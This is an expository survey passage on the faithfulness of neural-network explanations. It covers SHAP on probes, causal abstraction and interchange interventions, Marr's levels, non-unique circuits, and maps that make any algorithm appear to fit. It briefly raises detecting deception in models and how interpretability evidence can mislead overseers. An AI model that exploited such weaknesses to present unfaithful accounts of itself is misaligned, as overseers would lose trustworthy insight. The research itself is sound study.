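Explaining a model through a replacement model is one case of a wider problem, in which researchers compute an explanation from one system and present it as an account of another. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured the effects in one case in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

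They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses these features to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. A linear probe, which adds up weighted features, was right 76% of the time. SHAP divided the probe's output among the features. For the test, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each feature's activation inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

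Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, or 0.28 when the probe was a small neural network. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effects, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from chance. With the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no evidence of faithfulness. They are right, because all three methods explain the same probe, and where it differs from GPT-2, they can all be wrong about GPT-2 in the same way.

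These results are consistent with SHAP being faithful to the probe, since SHAP computes each feature's contribution to a linear probe exactly. But the probe and GPT-2 can use different features. Training penalises the probe's non-zero weights, and only about 1,400 of the 32,768 features kept a non-zero weight. If features A and B nearly always occur together, the probe can give B a weight of zero without losing accuracy. SHAP then correctly gives B a score of zero, even if GPT-2 relies on it.

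Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately tested the scores on GPT-2 because the explanation is supposed to be about the language model. That is reasonable when someone uses the scores to claim that a feature affects GPT-2, but a company that used the probe to sort reviews would need to test the scores on the probe instead. The choice between "wonderful" and "awful" is also only one sign of how GPT-2 handles sentiment, so the test could miss other ways a feature affects it.

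The failure on direction may have a more mundane cause. The raw weights of the linear probe did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences, and for a linear probe the averaged score of a feature is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation in those sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in the bracket is mostly chance, and chance can reverse the sign of the score. Scores for single sentences don't have this problem to the same degree. Among active features, their average correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.14, against −0.31 for the averaged scores.

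Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at picking out the features whose activations had changed, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it scored 0.52. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, in which case low scores across all the features don't mean that nothing changed.

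### What the definitions have in common

The table applies each test to the explanation "yes, because of A", or to its nearest equivalent.

| Measure | What it explains | What it compares | Result for "because of A" | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Bhatt and colleagues) | One output, by scores | Summed scores and changes in the output | No value | The unit and zero point of the scores |
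| Infidelity (Yeh and colleagues) | One output, by scores | Predicted and actual changes in the output | 0.5 for single deletions; perfect if both words go | Whether other changes would favour other scores |
| Sufficiency | One output, by marked words | The full text and the marked words alone | Perfect | Whether other words would also have been enough |
| Comprehensiveness | One output, by marked words | The text with and without the marked words | Worst possible | How the marked words combine |
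| Circuit faithfulness | A behaviour, by components | The intact network and the circuit alone | Perfect | Whether other components do the same work |
| Matching outputs | A whole network, by a readable one | The outputs of the two networks | Perfect for a replacement that checks A first | Whether the mechanisms match |
| Intervention on the original | A step inside the network | The predicted and actual effects of changing a state | Refutes that replacement | Whether there are other routes to the answer |

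Self-explanations, English labels for neurons, and causal abstraction have their own tests of faithfulness. Causal abstraction matches a network's states to those of a simple algorithm.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that measures for attributions and rationales share a single meaning of faithfulness. The paper rewrites eight of them in one form and finds that they all check a claim drawn from the explanation against the model's outputs for chosen inputs. They differ in the claim, the inputs compared and how the results are combined. On this view, faithfulness is one relation that the general definition doesn't fully specify. The paper also argues, independently of the eight measures, that highlighting a word doesn't by itself make a specific claim. It could mean that the word was enough for the answer or that the answer depended on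 it, and nobody can check the highlight's accuracy before choosing between the two.

The second argument is convincing and applies to circuits as well. The first is weaker as evidence that fields share a meaning, because the common form covers only measures that alter the input and observe the output, while circuit ablations and the Dallas test change states inside the network. The paper gives an example of a deeper disagreement, in which one person calls an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it, and another calls it faithful if removing it lowers the model's score. Research on circuits comes close to the first position, and research on rationales to the second. The two positions differ over which facts about a model an explanation has to match, and no choice of test inputs can settle that.

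Researchers in all of these fields share a basic meaning: an explanation is faithful if what it claims about a particular system is true, however convincing people find it. This rules out plausibility as a test of faithfulness but doesn't determine which formula to use to measure it. In the A-or-B model, for example, it is true that A was enough but false that A was needed. "Because of A" can mean either, so its score can range from perfect to the worst possible, depending on the formula.

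## Does faithfulness depend on the level of description?

The usual definition of faithfulness compares an explanation with the model's true reasoning process, as if there were only one way to describe that process. Consider a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. When it receives 1, 2 and 3 and outputs 6, all of these statements may be true of it:

- It returned the sum of the three numbers.
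- It added 2 and 3, and then added 1.
- One of its units represented the sum of the last two numbers.
- It multiplied its inputs by its weights, added up the products and did the same again in the next layer.

The statements describe the network's task, its algorithm, one of its features and its arithmetic. "The network's actual reasoning" could refer to any of them, so nobody can compare an explanation with it before choosing a level of description.

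The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels of analysis in 1982, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to language models. The *computational* level concerns what problem a system solves and why. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations it uses and the steps it performs. The *implementation* level concerns the physical parts, or in a language model the weights and units, that carry out those steps. A description at one level does not determine the level below, because several algorithms can compute the same sum and many sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm.

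### Swapping a state between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, showed how to test claims at the algorithmic level, using the addition of three numbers as their example. Their test of the claim "it adds the first two numbers first" has four steps:

1. Write the claim as an algorithm, with a variable for each intermediate result. Here $P = a + b$, and the output is $P + c$.
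2. Choose an *alignment map*, the function that says which network states count as which values of the variable. The simplest kind picks one unit and reads its number as the value of $P$.
3. Run the network on a *base* input, but overwrite that unit with the value it has for another input, the *source*. Do the same to $P$ in the algorithm. This swap is an *interchange intervention*.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

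Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7). Three claims about the network lead to three different predictions:

| Claim | Variable | Its value for the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds the first two numbers first | $a+b$ | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| It adds the last two numbers first | $b+c$ | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| It returns the sum | $a+b+c$ | 16 | 16 |

Without a swap, all three algorithms output 6, so only the intervention can distinguish them. Even then, not every source distinguishes the two orders of addition. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (4, 5, 6), for which both orders give 12. The two orders agree whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount.

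Now suppose the network has two intermediate units. One holds a copy of $a$, the other holds $b+c$, and the network outputs their sum. Overwriting the second unit changes the output to 13, so "it adds the last two numbers first" passes the test. Overwriting the copy of $a$ gives 9, and overwriting both units gives 16. No swap gives 12, so "it adds the first two numbers first" is unfaithful to this network. "It returns the sum", which doesn't specify an order, is faithful because swapping both units transfers the whole total, as that claim predicts.

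An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network, under a given alignment map, if the two respond alike to all matching interventions. When the match is imperfect, researchers report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the outputs agree:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbb{1}\bigl[N_{x \leftarrow x'} = A_{x \leftarrow x'}\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is a set of pairs of base $x$ and source $x'$. $N_{x \leftarrow x'}$ is the network's output for the base after the swap, and $A_{x \leftarrow x'}$ is the algorithm's. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Someone might mistake the unit that holds $b+c$ for one that holds $a+b$. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the algorithm that adds in the wrong order still matches the network on 6.7% of all possible swaps by coincidence.

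The states of a trained network rarely equal the values of the algorithm's variables, so the map has to translate between them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example with a small network whose output counts as "true" if it is above zero. For one input, an internal value is −0.34 and the output is −1.2, or "false". Overwriting the internal value with 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, or "true". Setting the matching variable of a logical formula to "true" also changes the formula's answer from "false" to "true".

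The method also works on harder tasks, and networks can fail it. Geiger and colleagues examined two models that judge how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. They compared both models with an algorithm that relates matching phrases and combines the results. A model based on BERT, a pretrained language network, answered 88% of the test questions correctly and partly matched the algorithm. An LSTM network answered 46% correctly and did not match it.

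### Perfectly faithful and nearly empty

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the three-number experiment on a real language model, GPT-2 small. They trained it until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then searched each of its 12 layers for a part of the activations that behaved like the variable in each claim.

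The description "it returns the sum" was perfectly accurate at every layer. Up to layer 4, GPT-2 also held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the total remained. Between those layers, every claim about the order of addition was at most partly accurate. "It adds the first two numbers first" was more accurate than the claims about other orders, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second.

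Pîslar and colleagues call "it returns the sum" the trivial model. It is perfectly faithful but leaves the network a black box. Claims that only locate a computation also have little content. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through chosen neurons, amounts to testing an algorithm with only three variables: the input, the neurons' state and the output.

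A more detailed claim can be wrong in more ways. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure an explanation's *strength* alongside its accuracy. Strength is the share of inputs for which the explanation describes at least one intermediate step. They also let an explanation assign different algorithms to different inputs. In a second experiment, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical formulas. No single algorithm was perfectly accurate on more than half of the formulas, but one combination was perfectly accurate on 75% and another on 88%.

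When Pîslar and colleagues required an accuracy of only 80%, every algorithm they tried covered all 64 formulas. The only possible answers were "true" and "false", so a wrong algorithm could often predict the right answer by luck. An accuracy of 80% therefore could not show which intermediate steps the network took in this experiment.

### Faithful under a stated map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this framework in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to explain what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm. They regard explanations in terms of algorithms as causal explanations, which must show what would happen if something were different. A system can therefore implement an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, perhaps after a *translation*. A translation redescribes the system with new variables without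 losing information, for example by replacing two numbers with their sum and difference.

They allow translations because trained networks usually spread information over many units. In one of their examples, a network sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Earlier experiments found no set of units that behaved like the variable "the objects in this pair match". Researchers later found such a variable by rotating the activations, so that each new variable was a weighted sum of several units.

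On this account, an explanation is faithful only relative to a specified level and map. "It returns the sum" and "it adds the last two numbers first" can both be faithful to the same network, because the first only leaves out a detail that the second includes. "It adds the first two numbers first" is still unfaithful to that network. The account therefore allows explanations at several levels without treating all explanations as equally good, which is a strong reason to accept it.

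A map can perform some of the computation that an explanation attributes to the network. Suppose the three-number network copies $a$, $b$ and $c$ into three separate units before it computes $b+c$. Someone could choose a map that treats the copies of $a$ and $b$ together as the variable $P$, with their sum as its value. Swapping both copies gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as "it adds the first two numbers first" predicts, and the prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs. Yet the network still adds the last two numbers first, and none of its units ever holds $a+b$, which only the map computes.

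Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that the problem is general, and discuss a proof that, with unrestricted maps, almost any suitable algorithm fits a network. They reply that an experimenter can learn how to control the network from even a contrived map. They find it hard to see what more anyone could demand if the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour.

People usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs, however, and how well they can do so depends on the map. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and our explanation is that the child checks whether each pair matches. We should then expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. A map that fits only the shapes and faces would give us no reason to. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore want maps that pick out states "native to how the system works", and suggest that the right restrictions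 on maps may differ between brains and networks. They also cite experiments in which variables found with simple linear maps helped researchers predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as the same price comparison in another currency.

### Explanations that networks already contain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think there is something in the network itself for an explanation to match. A network that performs well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data, which give it an internal structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its *ur-explanation*. An explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

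They turn this into a comparison of states. For inputs from a stated distribution, the explanation has to give intermediate states $s_i$ that closely match the network's activations $x_i$ at every layer $i$. They contrast this with *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires only the same outputs. The network with two intermediate units shows the difference when the input is (1, 2, 3):

| | Intermediate states | Output |
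|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 and 5 | 6 |
| "It adds the last two numbers first" | 1 and 5 | 6 |
| "It adds the first two numbers first" | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| "It returns the sum" | none | 6 |

All three explanations are behaviourally faithful, but only the first has explanatory faithfulness. The comparison also exposes the map that did the addition itself, because however that map interprets the copies of $a$ and $b$, the network then holds 1 and 5, while the explanation requires 3 and 3.

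To show that there is an ur-explanation to find, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. In its original form, the argument is that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it twice:

- A network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal states corresponded to nothing in the world.
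- If an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and interventions confirm what the activations represent, it would be a miracle if the explanation were not roughly faithful.

The argument gives a good reason to think that explanations of networks can be right or wrong. It doesn't support their further claim that each network has only one ur-explanation. A short account and a more detailed one can both make successful predictions and both be roughly true.

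The definition also needs a map from the model's internal states to the states in the explanation. In the explanation "it adds the last two numbers first", the result of the first step is a single number, 5, while a layer of GPT-2 small holds 768 numbers at each position in the text. Someone has to decide how to read a 5 from those 768 numbers before checking whether the states match.

The definition doesn't favour a useful level of description either. A complete record of the network's arithmetic matches every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and agree that it is usually a poor one, because it is neither short nor illuminating. It is as trivially faithful as "it returns the sum", which is faithful because it records no steps at all.

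Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by making explanatory faithfulness a property of the algorithmic level. But this is a choice, and other researchers divide the field differently. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), for example, holds that research on networks' internals is strongest at the implementation level and experiments with prompts at the computational level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on its user's concepts and aims. They endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

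These concessions bring Ayonrinde and Jaburi close to Geiger, Harding and Icard. Faithfulness to a network's mechanism is well defined once people have fixed the inputs, the precision and the way to compare states. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that the network then determines whether an explanation is faithful, and their demand for a match at every layer is a useful limit on which maps are allowed.

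### Choosing a level for a purpose

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues against searching for one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the true level of life. The levels often fit inside one another. One scientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in explaining memory, while another explains the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Both explanations describe mechanisms, and the lower-level mechanism is no more real than the higher-level one.

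Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the level based on their goal. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need to divide the model into different parts than someone who wants to detect deception. For the three-number network, "It returns the sum" is enough to predict the output for (4, 5, 7), but an engineer who plans to remove one of the network's units has to know that the unit holds $b+c$.

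In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers typically pick a level of description arbitrarily, for instance because earlier studies used it. Many researchers looked for meaning in single neurons until evidence suggested that it was better to look at directions in the activations.

Vilas and colleagues recommend choosing the algorithm's operations and the network's parts together, so that they fit each other. Neuroscientists did this with speech. They had long suspected that understanding speech involves cutting it into segments, and they made progress by studying rhythms in groups of neurons instead of connections between individual neurons. A finding at one level may also not help with a task that depends on another level. Vilas and colleagues cite research on factual recall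 in which locating the layers of a GPT model that carried a fact did not show researchers how to edit that fact.

Williams and colleagues go further and propose judging a division into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it matches a network's "real" structure. The comparison with biology doesn't justify this. Cells and organs are both legitimate parts because both exist and have effects, and a biologist who made up an organ would be wrong at every level. Similarly, people's goals can determine which questions they ask about a network, but not which answers are correct. The proposed standards also still depend on the network's real structure, because an explanation that misdescribes its parts will sooner or later predict the wrong result of an intervention.

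### Do words like "believes" let plausibility back in?

If people can choose the level of description, they may choose the one they find most convincing. Because a person might add the first two numbers first, Geiger and colleagues started with the claim that a network does the same. Words such as "believes" and "plans" are even more tempting because readers understand them immediately. Jacovi and Goldberg found that people readily explain a system's behaviour in such terms, and Zerilli even recommends explanations that mention beliefs and goals.

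*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* argues that describing models in ordinary language is useful because it allows "productive vagueness", which lets researchers make a hypothesis as precise as their understanding allows. But vagueness can also make a false explanation harder to disprove. Suppose a chatbot uses short words and simple examples, and its developer says that it "believes the user is a child". Readers will probably imagine an internal state that represents the user's age. The chatbot might have no such state and simply use short words when the user does.

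The best reply is that a word's appeal may decide which hypothesis people test, but not whether the hypothesis passes. Both Geiger, Harding and Icard and Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three conditions for saying that a state represents something. For the chatbot, they would work like this:

- *Information*: the state differs between conversations with children and conversations with adults.
- *Use*: the chatbot relies on the state. If an experimenter removes the information about age from it, the chatbot stops adapting its language to the user.
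- *Misrepresentation*: the state can be wrong. If an experimenter copies it from a conversation with a child into one with an adult, the chatbot talks to the adult as if to a child.

A state that only tracks short words might pass all three tests on ordinary conversations, because children tend to use short words. The experimenter should also try unusual conversations, such as one in which a child uses long words but mentions being eight years old. If the state represents age, it should still indicate a child. As in the example of the arrows, an explanation should hold for inputs nobody used to find the map.

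Saying that a model "plans" adds a claim about time. If a model planned the ending of a story, an internal state from early in the story should represent the ending and influence what comes later. An experimenter could replace that state with one from a story with a different ending, keep the next few sentences the same, and see whether the ending changes. If it does, the influence can't have passed through the text of those sentences.

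Few explanations in everyday language have passed such tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) considers research on networks' mechanisms indispensable, but finds that it has so far only partly explained processes simpler than high-level cognitive abilities. Williams and colleagues say it is still an open question whether advanced models have the mental states that lying requires.

Someone could also use "believes" without claiming that any matching state exists. Dennett's advice to treat a chess computer as a player who wants to win is meant only to predict its moves. Such a description is at the computational level, like "it returns the sum", and can be faithful at that level if its predictions hold. But it gives an engineer no reason to expect a state they could find and change. A developer who says that a model "believes" something should state which of the two claims they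 are making.

This reply doesn't stop people from choosing the most flattering of several true descriptions. A bank could say, perhaps accurately, that its model "estimates the risk that a borrower won't repay" without mentioning that it relies mainly on postcodes. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs the description that includes the postcodes. When the level of description is chosen to suit a purpose, it should be the purpose of the person who has to rely on the explanation, not that of the developer who gives it.

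## Can several conflicting explanations of one network all be faithful?

Two explanations of a network conflict when they address the same behaviour at the same level and pass the same tests, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels, such as "it returned the sum" and "it added the last two numbers first", do not conflict and can both be faithful. Explanations that answer different questions, such as why a bank's model refused one applicant and which applicants it refuses most often, do not conflict either.

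In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts. They borrowed a term from statistics, where a model is *identifiable* if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of parameter values. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard of validity. Researchers seldom say they expect an explanation to be unique, but Méloux and colleagues quote several papers, including Wang and colleagues' paper on GPT-2 small, that speak of discovering "the circuit" for a task.

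### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer can try every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways to search for an explanation:

- *Where-then-what* starts with a circuit that gives the right answers without the rest of the network. The researcher then interprets each neuron in it as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and checks that the neuron's activations are consistent with that gate.
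- *What-then-where* starts with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both". The researcher then looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate results when their states are swapped between two inputs.

In one network, the first search found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the second search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

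They repeated the searches on many networks that each computed a simple gate. As hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

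Training affected these numbers:

- Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate on average, but the decline stopped at about four gates.
- Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted.
- Noise in the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.
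- Some networks with random weights happened to compute a gate without any training, and they had several explanations too.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that better training alone would remove the problem.

### How many of these explanations really conflict?

The totals exaggerate the disagreement. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list 56 formulas for XOR, of which only four fitted. Two of the four are

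$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lnot\bigl((A \land B) \lor \lnot(A \lor B)\bigr)$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They use the same neurons. A neuron that the first formula reads as "not both", the second reads as "both", with 0 and 1 exchanged. That is a difference in labels, and hardly a rival account of the network.

Many of the interpreted circuits have a similar problem. One circuit has 24 interpretations. In half of them, a certain neuron computes NAND ("not both inputs are 1"), and in the other half it computes NOR ("neither input is 1"). The only difference is the cut-off above which its activation counts as 1:

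| Inputs that are 1 | Activation | Reading with cut-off −0.003 | Reading with cut-off 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND | NOR |

The neuron's activation falls as more inputs are 1, so "NAND" and "NOR" both roughly describe it. An intervention could show which description better fits how the rest of the network uses the neuron. If later neurons use it as NAND, changing its activation from the top row's value to the middle row's shouldn't change the output. The where-then-what search didn't include that test.

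The circuits may not conflict either. In the model that outputs 1 if a text contains word A or word B, the paths for A and B are each a perfect circuit for a text with both words. Each path is enough to produce the output, but neither is the whole mechanism. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest a stricter standard, which would require a causal reason for leaving a component out.

XOR is also an easy test for a wrong algorithm to pass. It has only four inputs, so there are 16 pairs of inputs to swap between, and the output is always 0 or 1.

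Some conflicts remain. In the network that four formulas fit, two neurons each pass the test for "A or B". An engineer who wanted to remove that value would need to know whether to change one neuron or both.

### Larger networks

Nobody can list every explanation of a large network, but researchers can look for examples of conflict. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched only its last few layers, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' results. Each of these forms a circuit for the whole network when combined with the unchanged earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

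Later papers examined language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that have different components but carry out identical functions, in open Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) used models from three families to test every subset of small groups of neurons that a researcher might report as the cause of an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

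*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different but defensible methods of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Which circuit a researcher reports therefore matters more than it might if the circuits did exactly the same thing. The paper is about explanations filed as evidence. A company allowed to choose among such circuits could file the one that suits it best.

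### A map that makes any algorithm fit

The tests in the what-then-where search depend on an alignment map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Their maps translate a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables. They swap one of these variables between two inputs, translate the result back into activations and run the rest of the network.

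They proved that, with unrestricted maps of this kind, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead the rest of the network to give it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
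5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The proof builds a map that computes the algorithm's answers itself. By the second assumption, a layer's activations determine the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. The map can store a unique code for all this information in each new variable. Swapping one variable then gives a mixture of two codes, which no ordinary input would produce. The map has to translate this mixture back into activations, but there is no restriction on which ones. Since the codes determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap, the map can translate the mixture into activations that lead the network to that answer. There are so many possible activations that the map never has to use the same ones twice.

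One explanation of a network that adds three numbers might be that it "adds the first two numbers first". If so, replacing that first sum for the base (1, 2, 3) with the one for the source (4, 5, 7) should make the network output 9 + 3 = 12. The map translates this mixture of base and source into some unused activations from which the network outputs 12, so the claim passes regardless of the order in which the network adds.

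The second assumption is essential. Suppose a layer holds only the first number and the sum of the other two. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (4, 7, 5) then produce the same state, (4, 12), but the claim predicts 12 after a swap with the first source and 14 after a swap with the second. No map can produce both answers from the same state. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with unlimited numerical precision, typical language models almost certainly meet the second assumption before training.

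Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, because a proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. One task, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, was to end a sentence with the right name. For this task, Sutter and colleagues chose an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. They tested it on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy still reached 100%.

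The theorem doesn't predict this result, because a model with random weights violates the fifth assumption. Most likely, the activations still contained information about the sentence, and the map learned to use it to do the task. Someone who saw only the perfect score would wrongly conclude that the model keeps track of the order of the names.

Complicated maps can also hide where a computation happens. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, accuracy with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, as if the intermediate results were no longer there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

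Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow any map, the test is uninformative, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that the network stores in another form. For instance, other researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle.

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before, when they asked what makes a physical system carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the computation's states. Geiger and colleagues recount that "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers to look for a stricter condition. One of them, David Chalmers, proposed that the system must also have parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. The new theorem shows that matching under interventions isn't strict enough either, unless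 researchers also restrict the map.

### Are linear maps safe?

A linear map can't contain a table of answers, so it can't do what the map in the proof does. There is also reason to expect networks to store information linearly. Each layer starts by computing weighted sums of the activations it receives, which is enough to read a value stored along a direction. Decoding a more complicated arrangement would take further steps.

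The experiments on Pythia support this to some extent. A model with 410 million parameters began to solve the names task only after about 3,000 training steps. Accuracy with a complicated map was nearly perfect throughout training, while accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps.

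*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, found that linear maps can also mislead. It describes a hypothetical English language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

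Suppose the extra neuron holds −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the verb direction holds −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). A linear map can treat the diagonal between these two directions as a single variable. Swapping that variable from the second sentence into the first adds 2 to both numbers:

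$$(-2, -1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)$$

The verb value is now 1, so the model continues with "are". In the model's normal operation, the subject's gender has no effect on the number of the verb, but here it appears to control it. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, because the map uses one direction to read the input and an unrelated one to change the output.

Two checks would expose the error in this invented case. The first is to change the extra neuron alone, which has no effect on the verb. The second is to run the model without any swap. It continues the sentence about the woman with "is", while the false explanation predicts "are". Real models are harder to check because nobody knows in advance which directions are unconnected. Sutter and colleagues concede that it is difficult to define when two directions operate independently. They found parasite features in real models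 on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching the network under intervention is necessary for an explanation to be faithful but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

### Ways to choose between explanations

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation that passes, or the smallest circuit, did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why anyone should reject a completely different account because it needs one more neuron. Simplicity is more useful for judging maps. A researcher can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and use that score as the zero point, in which case the perfect score on the names task would not count as evidence.

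Success on new inputs is a stronger requirement. In the names task, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the sentences contained only names that the maps hadn't seen in training. This suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding something general in the model. The new inputs therefore have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the explanation. Some tasks, such as XOR, don't allow this test because they have no new inputs.

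Méloux and colleagues also recommend the framework by Vilas and colleagues, in which an explanation must pass several kinds of test. This helps only if the tests can fail for different reasons, because two searches that both use linear maps could find the same parasite feature.

Another response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, without requiring it to be unique. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different entities but predict the same results. They also recount a dispute over whether a common method for finding alignment maps produces illusions. The method's defenders replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

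Calling conflicting explanations faithful is reasonable when they predict the same result for every possible test, as the two versions of mechanics do. Explanations of networks usually agree only on the tests run so far. For example, the explanation that gender determines the verb lets an experimenter change the verb, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the model treats ordinary sentences about women.

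### Comparing networks without choosing an explanation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask instead whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. By this standard, formulas that differ only in which value is labeled 0 and which is labeled 1 should count as one interpretation.

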